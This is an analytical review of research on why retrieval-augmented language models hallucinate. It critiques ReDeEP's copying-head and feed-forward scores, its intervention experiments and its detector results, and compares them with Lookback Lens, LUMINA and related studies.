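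The length of the source may also matter. Across the news summaries of all six models, the average number of marked passages per response rose from 0.29 for the shortest third of the articles to 0.44 for the longest third. The other two tasks showed no such trend. Because ECS selects 10% of the source's tokens, it averages 20 vectors for an article of 200 tokens and 100 for one of 1,000. This difference could raise or lower the score regardless of how well the model uses the article.

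RAGTruth's annotations would allow a stricter comparison. The annotators marked where each hallucination begins and ends, so one could compare the tokens inside a marked passage with the other tokens of the same response, keeping the task, the document and the source length the same. Llama-2-7B-chat's hallucinated responses contain an average of 1.8 marked passages, and much of the surrounding text may be faithful. Suppose a response has 150 tokens, 10 of them in a marked passage, and a head's ECS is 0.10 in that passage and 0.25 elsewhere. The response's average is then 0.24, so a drop of 0.15 where the error occurs lowers the average by only 0.01, half as much as the invented difference between tasks.

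### Disrupting the components

Correlations alone could not establish a cause, so Sun and colleagues also changed the components directly. They measured how much each change increased the model's loss, using only truthful responses. A token's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. If the probability of the correct "9" falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the loss rises by 0.47, from 0.22 to 0.69.

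In the attention experiment, the researchers replaced the attention scores of the 32 highest-ranked copying heads with random numbers from a normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), then applied the softmax as usual. In a text of 300 tokens, the largest resulting weight is typically around 0.04, so a head that had put 0.8 on the document's "9" would now spread its attention thinly across the whole text. As a control, they did the same to the head nearest each copying head in the same layer, excluding the 32 copying heads themselves.

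The feed-forward experiment multiplied the output of the five layers most closely related to hallucination by ten. The controls were the nearest feed-forward layers.

Both changes increased the loss more than the same change to the controls. Sun and colleagues call the differences significant but show them only in a chart and name no statistical test. The chart's scale is marked from 0 to 0.4 for the attention heads and from −2 to 4 for the feed-forward layers. Sun and colleagues take the results as evidence that copying heads and Knowledge FFNs are causally related to hallucination.

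Random attention might do more harm in an early layer than in a late one because more layers depend on it, so it was sensible to match the control heads by layer. This rules out layer as the explanation, but not differences in the size of the heads' outputs. The copying-head ranking favours heads whose OV tables have a large trace, and such heads are likely to write large vectors. Scrambling the attention of a head with a large output disturbs the residual stream more than scrambling one that writes very little, even if neither head was reading anything important. Controls with outputs of similar size would have separated the effect of copying from the effect of output size.

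A higher loss is also an indirect sign of hallucination. Sun and colleagues reason that a model with a higher loss on the truthful answer is more likely to write an untruthful one. But the loss also rises if the altered model becomes worse at grammar, or if it is more likely to write that the mission "brought back" the samples when the truthful answer says "collected", which is equally true. To test whether the altered model hallucinates more, the researchers would have had to let it write new answers and check them against the documents.

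The tenfold increase is also hard to interpret because it can turn a harmless preference into a wrong answer. Suppose a feed-forward layer favours "7" over "9" by one point, while the rest of the model favours "9" by three. The model correctly writes "9", which leads by two points. If the layer's output is multiplied by ten, the layer favours "7" by ten points, and "7" wins by seven. The experiment shows that too much output from these layers can spoil a good response, but not whether they ever produce that much when the model hallucinates without intervention.

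The main limitation of both experiments is that they used only truthful responses. Like the removal of retrieval heads, they show that the model needs these components for good answers, but not that the components failed in bad ones. Patching the copying heads' output from a run that answered correctly into one that went wrong would test this more directly. Sun and colleagues' repair method, AARF, acts on suspect answers as the model writes them, but it strengthens heads and weakens feed-forward layers at the same time, so it doesn't separate their effects.

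### Removing feed-forward layers

For the conference version, Sun and colleagues added an experiment in the opposite direction. Following an earlier study of knowledge conflicts, they removed the feed-forward part of one layer at a time from Llama-2-7B and measured the model's bias towards memorised answers. The table gives this bias in per cent for the three question-answering datasets.

| Dataset | Intact model | Layer 32 removed | Layer 16 removed | Layer 1 removed |
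|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1.44 | 0.52 | −1.61 | 1.33 |
| SQuAD | 5.10 | 1.24 | 2.18 | 3.30 |
| Natural Questions | 4.45 | 2.55 | 2.16 | no value |

The bias fell in every case with a result, and it fell least when the researchers removed layer 1. These results support the view that feed-forward layers contribute to memorised answers. Their support for the emphasis on late layers is less clear, because removing layer 16, in the middle of the network, reduced the bias most on two of the three datasets. Sun and colleagues attribute the effect to the middle and upper layers.

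The intact model's biases were small, at most about 5%. The experiment tested only three layers, and its published results don't include how many questions the model still answered correctly. Removing part of a layer can harm a model in many ways, and the missing value is due to a division by zero, so that condition apparently left nothing to count in the denominator. A weaker bias towards memory is only useful if the model gives the document's answer instead, which Pythia-6.9B mostly failed to do in Jin and colleagues' experiment.

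### Questions that the model can answer from memory

In the last part of the study, Sun and colleagues tested whether the scores depend on what the model already knows. They reran the prompts that had led to truthful responses, this time without the retrieved documents. GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, judged whether each new answer matched the original response. If it did, the researchers concluded that the model knew the answer and placed the original response in a "known" group.

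The known group had higher ECS and lower PKS than the hallucinated responses. Sun and colleagues conclude that when the model knows the truthful answer, its copying heads capture and retain the document's information more accurately, and its feed-forward layers add less memorised knowledge.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the answer. The known group consists entirely of truthful responses, and truthful responses already had higher ECS and lower PKS on average. To isolate the effect, the researchers would need to compare truthful responses that the model could have given from memory with those it could not. The chart's caption describes the hallucinated group as cases in which the model did not know the answer, but according to the described procedure, the researchers tested the model's knowledge only for the truthful group. In the case of the lunar samples, they would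 be unable to tell whether the model remembered the wrong figure or remembered the right one and still wrote something else.

The known group probably also has a different mix of tasks. Without any documents, a model may be able to explain how to prepare for an ultrasound, but it can hardly summarise a news article it has not been given or list a particular sandwich shop's opening hours. The known group must therefore consist mostly of answers to questions, whereas almost half of the hallucinated responses are descriptions of businesses. The difference in scores could again reflect this difference in tasks.

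PKS is lower when the model has the answer in memory. One might expect the opposite if the score measured how much memorised knowledge the feed-forward layers supply, as its name suggests. Sun and colleagues interpret the lower values as a sign that the model relies more on the document in these cases. It is at least as plausible that the document and the memory point to the same token, so the prediction settles early and the late layers change it little.

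The higher ECS has a similar problem. If Llama-2-7B-chat produced the correct figure of 1,935.3 grams from what it learned in training instead of copying it, its answer would resemble the document just as closely. Its copying heads could then receive high scores without having contributed to the figure.

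## Is the retrieved text left unread, or read and then lost?

A low External Context Score (ECS) means an answer has little in common with the parts of the document that a head attended to. Sun and colleagues see two possible causes. The heads may have attended to the wrong part, or they may have attended to the right part and the model then lost the information. Directing more attention to the document could help if the heads missed the figure of 1,935.3 grams, but it may do little if they attended to that figure and the model still wrote 1,731.

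### Four ways to lose a figure

Losing information can mean several things. The table uses invented numbers to distinguish four failures at the final "1" of the lunar answer. In a successful run, a copying head puts an attention weight of 0.8 on the document's "9" and adds 4 to the logit of "9".

| Failure | What to measure | Result in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The head reads the wrong place | Its attention weight on the document's "9" | 0.05 |
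| The head reads the "9" but writes the wrong content | What it adds to "9" and "7" by reading that position | 0.5 points to each |
| The head promotes "9", but other components outweigh it | What every head and feed-forward layer adds to the two digits | 4 points to "9" from the head, 6 points to "7" from the rest |
| The figure loses influence as the answer grows longer | The same quantities each time the answer needs the figure | 4 points to "9" in the first sentence, 1 point in the tenth |

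Attention weights can reveal that a head read the wrong place, but not whether it then wrote the right content. LOCOS showed how to measure writing separately from reading. For a wrong answer, one would have to measure writing for both the correct token and the one the model chose.

Changing the computation is a stronger test. If the head read from the wrong place, giving it the attention weights from a successful run should correct the answer, much as He and colleagues found for names in Qwen3-8B. If the head read the "9" but wrote the wrong content, its weights are already right, so the researcher has to replace its output instead. If other components outweighed the head, its weights and output both look normal and replacing them would change little, but disabling a component that strongly outweighed it should bring back the 9.

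The vectors at a figure's digits in the document stay the same as the model writes, because each position reads only earlier positions. If the figure loses influence over a long answer, the heads must be reading those vectors less or writing less about them, or their output must be opposed more strongly. Fading is therefore a pattern over time that one of the other three failures must cause.

### The passage that received the most attention

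Sun and colleagues investigated whether the main problem was misdirected attention or later loss of the retrieved content. They took RAGTruth responses in which Llama-2-7B-chat had hallucinated and split each retrieved document into passages with LangChain, an open-source toolkit. For each hallucinated part of a response, they selected the passage with the highest average attention score. They then used GPT-4o to check whether that passage could support the existence of a conflict in the response, giving it the prompt, the response, the hallucinated wording, the type of conflict, a reason and the passage.

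The answer was yes in 77.5% of cases and no in 22.5%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads mostly attend to the right information and the model loses it afterwards. They suggest copy suppression may be responsible but did not test this. They also take the result as support for their repair method, which strengthens the output of copying heads.

The figure of 77.5% is hard to interpret without knowing how often GPT-4o would have said yes to a random passage. If a document has five passages and only one contradicts the response, choosing at random would succeed 20% of the time, and 77.5% would be strong evidence that attention finds the right passage. If GPT-4o would say yes to three passages out of four, choosing at random would succeed 75% of the time. Sun and colleagues report neither the rate for random passages nor the typical number of passages per document.

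They also don't report how often the most-attended passage is relevant in truthful responses. If that rate is also 78%, attention to passages has nothing to do with the errors, but if it is 98%, misdirected attention could explain many of them.

A passage can also contain both the right text and the wrong text. In the ultrasound example, the range the model wrote is one clause away from the range it should have written. A splitter would probably keep the two in the same passage, so GPT-4o could approve that passage even if every head had read the wrong range. The 22.5% may therefore understate how often heads read the wrong place.

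The question to GPT-4o also presupposes a conflict between the document and the model's claim. When a model adds a claim that the document never mentions, no passage contradicts it, and it is unclear which passage would be the right one. Sun and colleagues do not explain in their description of the check how they treated these baseless additions.

The description also omits which heads and layers were averaged. If the average includes all 1,024 heads, it describes the model's attention as a whole, and the copying heads may have behaved differently. Even a copying head that attended to the right digit may have written too little information about it. "Lost after reading" can therefore mean either that the copying head wrote too little or that other parts of the model strongly counteracted what it wrote. Copy suppression would be an example of the second, since another head lowers the score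 that the copying head has raised.

### Attention in right and wrong answers

*Magnifying What Matters* (2026) makes the comparison with correct answers that this check lacks, using vision-language models that read text from images. When these models answered wrongly, their attention to the evidence still rose sharply in the middle-to-late layers and stayed above their attention to other parts of the image through the last layer. Attention to the evidence was almost as strong as when they answered correctly. The paper calls this "localization-without-utilization". The result fits Sun and colleagues' conclusion, though reading text from an image may add difficulties that text-only models don't face, such as recognising a blurred digit.

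In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) compared right and wrong answers from the text model Llama-2-7B-chat. The model answered 5,000 questions about films using lists of about 20 triples from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a triple, such as a film, the relation "release_year" and the year 2001. Every question needed only one step, so the triples that link the question to the answer also contain the answer.

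For each response, Li and colleagues calculated the attention to these linking triples minus the attention to everything else, averaged over all heads, layers and answer tokens. They also measured alignment as the cosine similarity between each answer token's vector in a late layer and the most similar retrieved triple.

Attention to the linking triples was 0.18 standard deviations higher in hallucinated answers than in truthful ones, while alignment with the retrieved facts was 0.60 standard deviations lower. Attention alone barely helped to detect errors. Its AUC, the chance of ranking a random hallucinated answer above a random truthful one, was 0.55 for Llama-2-7B and 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Alignment alone had an AUC of 0.63 in both models.

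For a one-step question, the linking triples are the text the model should attend to. Li and colleagues interpret high attention to them as over-reliance on a shortcut, but a simpler interpretation is that the model usually attended to the right text, whether or not it answered correctly.

Li and colleagues divide the responses at the median of each measure, which reveals some variation not visible in the averages. The table gives the share of hallucinated answers in each group.

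| | Weak alignment | Strong alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Less attention to the linking triples | 22.2% | 5.0% |
| More attention to the linking triples | 10.9% | 9.5% |

When alignment was weak, answers with less attention to the linking triples were wrong twice as often as those with more. Some of those errors may come from heads attending to the wrong place. When alignment was strong, answers with more attention to the triples were wrong more often.

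The median attention difference was 0.727, so if the weights add up to 1, the linking triples received about 86% of all attention. This is surprisingly high for an average over all heads, because many heads put much of their attention on the first token of the input. The calculation may have left some tokens out. Like ECS, the alignment measure doesn't identify the cause of a mistake, because an answer that names the wrong film will resemble the retrieved facts less whatever went wrong.

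### Looking back at the document

An earlier study found a much stronger link between attention and hallucination. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, measured how a head divides its attention between the given context and the answer so far. For each head and each generated token, they calculated the lookback ratio:

LR = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

A(context) is the head's average attention weight per context token, and A(new) is its average weight per token of the answer so far. For Llama-2-7B-chat, this gives 1,024 ratios per token, one per head. Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratios over a stretch of text and trained a logistic regression on the averages. The regression converts a weighted sum of them into a probability that the stretch was factual.

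The data came from 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions from Natural Questions. GPT-4o marked the hallucinated stretches, and it agreed with people in 97% of cases in a pilot with 70 summaries. When each stretch was either entirely factual or entirely hallucinated, a detector trained on answers reached an AUC of 0.85 on summaries, and one trained on summaries reached 0.82 on answers. With eight-token windows, which could contain both factual and hallucinated text, the AUC fell to 0.66 in both directions.

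In some heads, factual answers went with more attention to the document, but in many others they went with more attention to the model's own text. The result therefore doesn't establish that hallucinating models stop reading the document. Chuang and colleagues trained one detector on the 100 heads with the most positive regression weights and another on the 100 with the most negative. The two detectors did about equally well, with AUCs between 0.73 and 0.75, but neither matched the detector trained on all the heads. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the heads with negative weights keep the answer consistent with itself.

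The ratio also does not distinguish the relevant passage from the rest of the input. *LEMON* (2026), which still uses the same features, defines them over all prompt tokens. A head that attends to the instructions, the wrong paragraph or the first token of the input therefore counts as looking back just as much as one that attends to 1,935.3.

Attention to the first token is hard to interpret. In the needle test by Wu and colleagues, it accompanied invented answers. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, studied the numbers models use to cite their sources and found more attention to the first token when the citation was correct. They propose that models use this position to combine information already retrieved. A head that isn't reading the document at a given moment may not need to, because another head has already supplied what the model needs.

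The lookback ratio may also work for a more ordinary reason. When a model copies a phrase from an article, some heads have to attend to the article. Adding general advice or a linking sentence requires less attention to it. If the annotator marks the added advice as unsupported, low attention to the article will predict the label, even though the model hasn't lost anything it needed to copy.

Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to choose among eight possible continuations at each step. On a different set of 1,000 news articles, this reduced hallucinated summaries from 510 to 414. The method only selects among continuations the model has produced and does not change the attention weights, so the improvement shows that the detector is useful, but not that low attention caused the errors.

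### Does attention weaken in the later layers?

In *CoDA*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) attribute hallucinations to attention. They argue that a model can receive correct and sufficient evidence and still fail to copy the valuable information, letting memorised knowledge dominate. They report that hallucinated and factual tokens start to differ in the middle and late layers, as attention to the relevant context weakens. This appears to contradict the 77.5% check, in which attention mostly reached the right passage.

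The two diagnoses rest on nearly the same scores. Shi and colleagues adapt ECS to whole layers and use the Parametric Knowledge Score (PKS) as before. After normalising both, they combine them in a cumulative ratio for each token:

CR(l) = Σ PKS / Σ (PKS + ECS)

where both sums run over all layers from 1 to l. A higher ratio is supposed to mean that memorised knowledge has had more influence up to that point. They tested their method on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B, but present the layer-by-layer pattern only in charts. The gap between hallucinated and factual cases stays near zero in the early layers, widens sharply in the middle-to-late layers and then levels off.

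This ratio cannot show that attention weakened. Suppose the scores for a factual token add up to 4 for PKS and 6 for ECS, so the ratio is 4/10, or 0.4. For a hallucinated token, the ratio might rise to 0.5 because ECS falls to 4 while PKS stays the same, or because PKS rises to 6 while ECS stays the same. The first case fits the diagnosis of Shi and colleagues. The second fits a model that reads the document as usual but whose feed-forward layers counteract the retrieved content more strongly. Even a fall in ECS would not show that attention weakened, because ECS can also fall when a late feed-forward layer overrides a head that is working normally.

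Shi and colleagues improve on the earlier comparison by defining the gap between hallucinated and factual tokens instead of whole responses. To distinguish a failure to read the text from a later loss of its content, they would also have to report attention to the relevant evidence on its own. Their repair, which reweights attention in the selected layers, cannot substitute for that measurement, because extra attention to a document could also compensate for a strong conflicting signal from the model's memory.

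### Following the right answer to the last layer

If the correct answer is still in the last layer of a model that answers wrongly, some component must have read it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recover information from a model's internal vectors. In an artificial task with competing variables, the model had to choose from about 50 possible values. On trials where it chose the wrong one, the probe recovered the correct value from the final-layer residual stream with 0.739 accuracy, about 37 times chance.

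The paper converts such accuracies into amounts of information using Fano's inequality:

I ≥ ln C − H(e) − e · ln(C − 1)

Here C is the number of possible answers, e is the error rate, and H(e) = −e · ln e − (1 − e) · ln(1 − e) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right. The result is in nats, units of information like bits but based on natural logarithms. With 50 equally likely answers, perfect accuracy requires ln 50, or 3.91 nats. The model's own accuracy of 0.255 corresponds to at least 0.45 nats, and the probe's 0.739 to about 2.32. The paper treats the second figure only as a rough guide, because the probe's accuracy covers only cases the model answered wrongly.

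The paper describes the correct value as present but not used. The probe result is good evidence that many of these errors did not come from a complete failure to read. However, if each prompt contains only a few values, a probe trained on errors could beat chance by picking a value from the prompt that the model did not choose. The probe also doesn't show how the value was lost. In the lunar example, a head could have recorded the document's figure without promoting "9", or promoted "9" too weakly to outweigh "7".

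*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) found that a model's final layers increasingly emphasise its internal knowledge and reduce the influence of the retrieved text. This can remove noise when memory and document agree, but it does harm on hard questions that the model can't answer from memory. The finding suggests that other components outweigh what the heads have read. However, the study tracked whole representations, so it does not show how much any head adds to the correct token.

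*Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) similarly reports that when models answer wrongly, they often recognise the retrieved context but don't prioritise it effectively. It also reports higher entropy in these answers, meaning the model spread its probability over more options. For example, probabilities of 0.45 for "9" and 0.55 for "7" give an entropy of 0.69 nats, compared with 0.20 for 0.05 and 0.95. Entropy would therefore rise if the document and the model's memory supported different answers about equally. It would also rise if the model read nothing useful and had to guess, reaching 2.30 nats if the probability were spread evenly over all ten digits.

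The clearest case of misdirected reading comes from Pythia-160M, a very small model. *When Context Changes* (2026) examined it on texts in which a value changes and the model should give the current one. A similar text might first report a preliminary weight of 2,000 grams and later correct it to 1,935.3. Both figures are in the text, so a head that copies perfectly can still produce the old one.

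The researchers paired 96 successful cases with failed ones, used 43 pairs to rank the heads, and tested the ranking on the other 53. Replacing 12 of the model's 144 heads recovered 0.81 of the change in answer score that replacing all of them produced. Replacing more heads from the ranking raised this only to about 0.86. This experiment is close to the one missing from *ReDeEP*, because it relates particular heads to the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

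In one head that the researchers measured, the typical odds of attention to the old value over the current one were only about 1.3 to 1. If this head copied whatever it read and nothing else affected the answer, the two answers would have those same odds, though this need not hold for the whole model. Removing the heads that favoured the current value caused no more old-value errors than removing random heads, so the model's successes did not depend on those heads in any simple way.

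These results support both reading the wrong place and failing to use what was read, but they don't establish how common each is in ordinary retrieval. It remains especially hard to tell whether the copying heads wrote too weakly or other components opposed them strongly. Suppose "7" beats "9" by 1.5 points. The copying heads might have added 2 points to "9" instead of their usual 4, while other components added 3.5 to "7". Or the heads might have added their usual 4, while other components added 5.5 to "7". In both cases, the final logits would differ by the same amount, a probe could find the 9, and the heads could have the same attention weights.

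### Longer answers

A head might read a document less as its answer grows because the softmax divides attention among all earlier tokens, so every new token takes a share. Suppose the document's "9" has an attention score of 5 and every other token has a score of 0. With 300 tokens, the "9" receives a weight of 0.33. After the model has written another 1,000 tokens, the same score gives a weight of 0.10. The head can avoid this drop if its score for the "9" rises or if the other tokens' scores are low enough.

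The lookback ratio is a poor measure of this effect because it averages attention per token. Suppose a head always puts 0.8 of its attention on a prompt of 400 tokens and 0.2 on the answer generated so far. After 10 tokens of the answer, the ratio is 0.09. After 100 tokens it is 0.5, although the head's total attention to the prompt has not changed. The ratio could even rise while a head gradually stopped attending to the document.

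Dassen and colleagues describe a similar risk for citations, which they call attribution drift. As a report gets longer, the signals that connect a statement to its source may weaken, leading the model to cite the wrong document. They had two Llama models write reports from up to 15 documents, and another model judged whether each cited source supported the statement. The 3-billion-parameter model wrote about 782 tokens per report, and 93 of its 301 citations were wrong. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote about 1,091 tokens per report, and 107 of its 572 citations were wrong.

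The longer reports had the lower error rate, 19% against 31%, but the models also differ in size, so the comparison can't be used to test for drift. Errors near the end of a report could also have other causes, since a model may leave the harder or less well-documented points until last. To isolate the effect of length, researchers could have the same model state the weight of the lunar samples after 50, 500 and 1,000 tokens of unrelated text. Each time, they would record how much attention the copying heads put on the document's "9" and how much those heads add to that token's logit.

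## Does the explanation hold for other models, tasks and measures?

Sun and colleagues developed their explanation from the answers of one model, Llama-2-7B-chat. If copying heads lose the document's content and feed-forward layers add too much from memory, hallucinated answers outside that analysis should also have a low External Context Score (ECS) and a high Parametric Knowledge Score (PKS). A detector that uses the two scores therefore tests the explanation. Other researchers have since run similar tests on different models and tasks, often with their own scores.

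Trying the scores in a new setting tests the explanation only indirectly. If they fail there, that counts against the explanation, or at least against the scores. Success is harder to interpret, because ECS can be low even when every copying head worked normally.

### From two scores to a verdict

The *ReDeEP* detector gives each token t of an answer a hallucination score:

H(t) = α · Σ PKS(t) − β · Σ ECS(t)

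The first sum runs over a few selected feed-forward layers and the second over a few selected heads. The answer's score is the average over all tokens, and a higher score means a hallucination is more likely. Sun and colleagues describe the method as a regression, but for the published results they set α to 1 and searched for the best β between 0 and 2.

For Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth, the score uses one head, ten feed-forward layers and a β of 0.2. If the ten PKS values for a token add up to 0.5 and the head's ECS is 0.8, the score is 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.34. If ECS falls to 0.3, the score rises to 0.44.

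A second version works with chunks of text instead of tokens:

1. Software splits the document and the answer into chunks of at most 256 characters.
2. For each chunk of the answer, each selected head picks the document chunk that receives the most attention on average.
3. BGE, a separate model that converts text into vectors, produces one vector for each of the two chunks. Their cosine similarity is the head's ECS.
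4. PKS is the average over the tokens in the answer chunk, and the formula combines the two scores as before.

As in the token version, a head only selects what to compare, but here the compared vectors come from BGE rather than Llama-2. BGE would probably give very similar vectors to two sentences that differ only in saying 1,935.3 grams or 1,731 grams. This version of ECS should therefore be better at detecting unrelated additions than at detecting that a model has lost a figure.

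### Which score carries the result?

Sun and colleagues tested the detector on two datasets. RAGTruth's test set has 450 answers per model, and about half of Llama-2-7B's are hallucinated. Dolly (AC, for "accurate context") contains summaries, answers to questions and extracted information. The table gives the AUC of each score alone and of both together.

| Model and version | RAGTruth: PKS | RAGTruth: ECS | RAGTruth: both | Dolly: PKS | Dolly: ECS | Dolly: both |
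|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, token | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama-2-7B, chunk | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-13B, token | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Llama-2-13B, chunk | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B, token | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3-8B, chunk | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

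The two scores together always did better than either alone, as expected if both capture something relevant. On RAGTruth, ECS accounted for most of the performance, and adding PKS to the token version raised the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02. On Dolly, PKS did better than ECS in three of the six cases, sometimes only slightly. For Llama-3-8B, the chunk version with both scores was barely better than PKS alone.

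These results also depend on tuning. After ranking heads by their correlation with hallucination, Sun and colleagues used validation data to choose the number of heads, the number of layers and β separately for each model, dataset and version of the detector. For Llama-3-8B, the token version used one head and one feed-forward layer on Dolly. On RAGTruth it used 3 heads and 30 of the 32 feed-forward layers, which can hardly be a specialised group of late layers that stores knowledge.

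The number of heads often made little difference to detection. In the chunk version for Llama-2-7B, the AUC stayed at about 0.73 to 0.74 as the number of heads varied up to about 30. For Llama-2-13B, it ranged from about 0.74 to 0.82. Sun and colleagues interpret these results as a sign of stability. The Llama-2-7B result also suggests that good detection does not require a particular small set of heads. A stronger test would be to use the heads selected on RAGTruth unchanged on Dolly, or to compare them with randomly chosen heads, but Sun and colleagues report neither.

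The detector's AUC of 0.73 to 0.75 on RAGTruth is also only slightly better than the 0.71 that Dubanowska and colleagues got with a rule that uses only the type of task. The published AUCs combine all three tasks, so they do not measure how well the detector separates good and bad answers to the same kind of request.

### Comparison with other detectors

*ReDeEP*'s lead on RAGTruth was small for both Llama-2 models. The best competitor for Llama-2-7B, RAGAS, uses GPT-4o-mini to check each claim in an answer against the document. It reached an AUC of 0.729, against 0.746 for the better version of *ReDeEP*. For Llama-2-13B, the best competitor reached 0.809 and *ReDeEP* 0.824. With 450 answers, the standard error of each AUC is about 0.02. The preprint by Sun and colleagues gives a larger lead for Llama-3-8B, 0.752 against 0.709.

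The best competitors to *ReDeEP* on Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B were classifiers that use a model's internal vectors but no theory of copying. Three such classifiers scored between 0.70 and 0.72 on the 7B model and between 0.80 and 0.81 on the 13B model. *ReDeEP* improved by a similar amount, so it probably scored higher on the larger model because that model's answers are easier to classify. Its higher score is not evidence that the explanation fits larger models better.

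The lead on Dolly was larger for the Llama-2 models, 0.79 against 0.71 for the 7B model and 0.84 against 0.72 for the 13B model. But Sun and colleagues used only 100 Dolly examples per model when they tested their repair method. If they tested the detector on the same examples, the standard error would be about 0.05.

The comparison also appears to contain an error. Four competing methods have the same results for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, to four decimal places and on both collections, in both the preprint and the conference version. Two of these methods are perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds the tokens of an answer, and length-normalised entropy, which measures how uncertain it is per token. Both depend on the probabilities a model computes, and the two models wrote different answers, so the match can hardly be a coincidence. Sun and colleagues probably entered one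 model's results twice.

*LUMINA* re-ran length-normalised entropy on RAGTruth and found AUCs of 0.70 for Llama-2-7B and 0.77 for Llama-2-13B, whereas Sun and colleagues had reported 0.59 for both. *ReDeEP* still outperformed entropy on these two models, but by much less than the original comparison suggested.

### Measuring the use of documents directly

*LUMINA* raises two objections to *ReDeEP*. First, the selection of heads and layers is specific to a model and a dataset, which limits how well the method generalises. Second, Sun and colleagues linked ECS and PKS to hallucination but never tested whether these scores measure how much a model uses its documents and its memory.

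The alternative score for document use comes from an experiment on the input. The model processes the same answer twice, once with the retrieved documents and once with random ones. If the documents matter, the predicted next token should change. With P(v) as the probability of token v given the retrieved documents and Q(v) as its probability given the random ones, the score is

E = Σ P(u)P(v)k(u,v) + Σ Q(u)Q(v)k(u,v) − 2 Σ P(u)Q(v)k(u,v)

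where each sum runs over all pairs of tokens u and v. The function k(u,v) is ½ · (1 + cos(u,v)), and cos(u,v) is the cosine similarity of the two tokens' embeddings.

The formula becomes simpler when written out. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the constant part of k cancels, which leaves

E = ½ · ‖p − q‖²

Here p is the average of all token embeddings, each scaled to length 1 and weighted by P, and q is the same average weighted by Q. The score measures how far the documents move the average meaning of the predicted token.

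For the lunar figure, suppose the model gives "9" a probability of 0.9 and "7" a probability of 0.1 with the right document, but 0.2 and 0.8 with a random one. If the embeddings of the two digits are at right angles, E = ½ × (0.7² + 0.7²) = 0.49. If their cosine similarity is 0.8, E is only about 0.10. The same change in probabilities therefore gives a lower E when the digits' embeddings are more alike.

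Even so, changing the documents is a more direct test than ECS, because a high score means that the documents affected the prediction. A high score doesn't mean that the model used the right part of them. In the ultrasound example, the score could be high because the model took its range from the passage, even though it used the wrong clause. The score could also be low for a correct answer if the model would have given the same answer from memory.

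For memory use, *LUMINA* measures how late the prediction settles:

R = Σ l · (1 − min(p_l / p_L, 1)) / Σ (l / H_l)

Both sums run over every layer l except the last. The logit lens gives p_l, the probability after layer l of the token that the model ranks first in its final output. That token's final probability is p_L, and H_l is the entropy of the prediction after layer l. Suppose a four-layer model gives "9" a final probability of 0.8. If the probabilities after the first three layers are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, the numerator is 0.875 + 1 + 0 = 1.875. If they are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the prediction settles later and the numerator is 0.875 + 1.75 + 2.25 = 4.875.

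Like PKS, this score treats late changes as a sign of memory use, but it counts changes from attention heads as well as from feed-forward layers. He et al. found that Qwen3-8B-Base copies names from the prompt partly in its last layers. A correctly copied name could therefore settle late and receive a high score for memory use.

The final hallucination score gives R and E equal weight and subtracts E from R. There are no heads or layers to select.

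### Four tests of the new scores

To check that the scores measure what they are supposed to, *LUMINA* tested four predictions on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B:

- The score for document use should be higher when the model has documents than when it has none.
- It should be higher for summaries than for answers to questions.
- The score for memory use should be higher without documents than with them.
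- It should be higher when the model describes a business from structured data than when it summarises news.

All four predictions held in all four models, with p-values below 0.001. This is an advance, because Sun and colleagues did not test their scores this way. But each test used more than 65,000 tokens, and tokens from the same answer are not independent, so the p-values exaggerate the certainty. The tests also compare averages, and a score that is higher on average without documents can still be wrong about a particular digit.

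The fourth prediction is the least convincing. In RAGTruth, business descriptions contain far more hallucinations than summaries, so a score that responded to hallucination for any reason could pass this test. *LUMINA* reports these tests only for its own scores, so it is unclear whether ECS and PKS would also pass them.

The comparison of hallucination detection methods included a second collection, HalluRAG, in which models answer questions about Wikipedia articles. GPT-4o wrote the questions and labelled the answers, and people verified the labels. The table gives AUCs for *ReDeEP*, LUMINA and length-normalised entropy.

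| Model | RAGTruth: ReDeEP | RAGTruth: LUMINA | RAGTruth: entropy | HalluRAG: ReDeEP | HalluRAG: LUMINA | HalluRAG: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | – | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

On RAGTruth, the new scores performed better for the Llama-2 models and about as well for the other two. The independent rerun also produced AUCs close to those Sun and colleagues reported, so their detection results are reproducible.

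On HalluRAG, *ReDeEP* did much worse than LUMINA and worse than plain entropy in every model. This fits the objection that selected heads don't transfer well, but doesn't prove it, because the researchers who ran the comparison don't explain how they chose *ReDeEP*'s heads for HalluRAG. HalluRAG is also small. The published precision and recall figures are consistent with 79 answers per model, of which 20, 12 and 10 are hallucinated for the three models. The AUC of 0.99 for Mistral-7B would then depend on about ten hallucinations.

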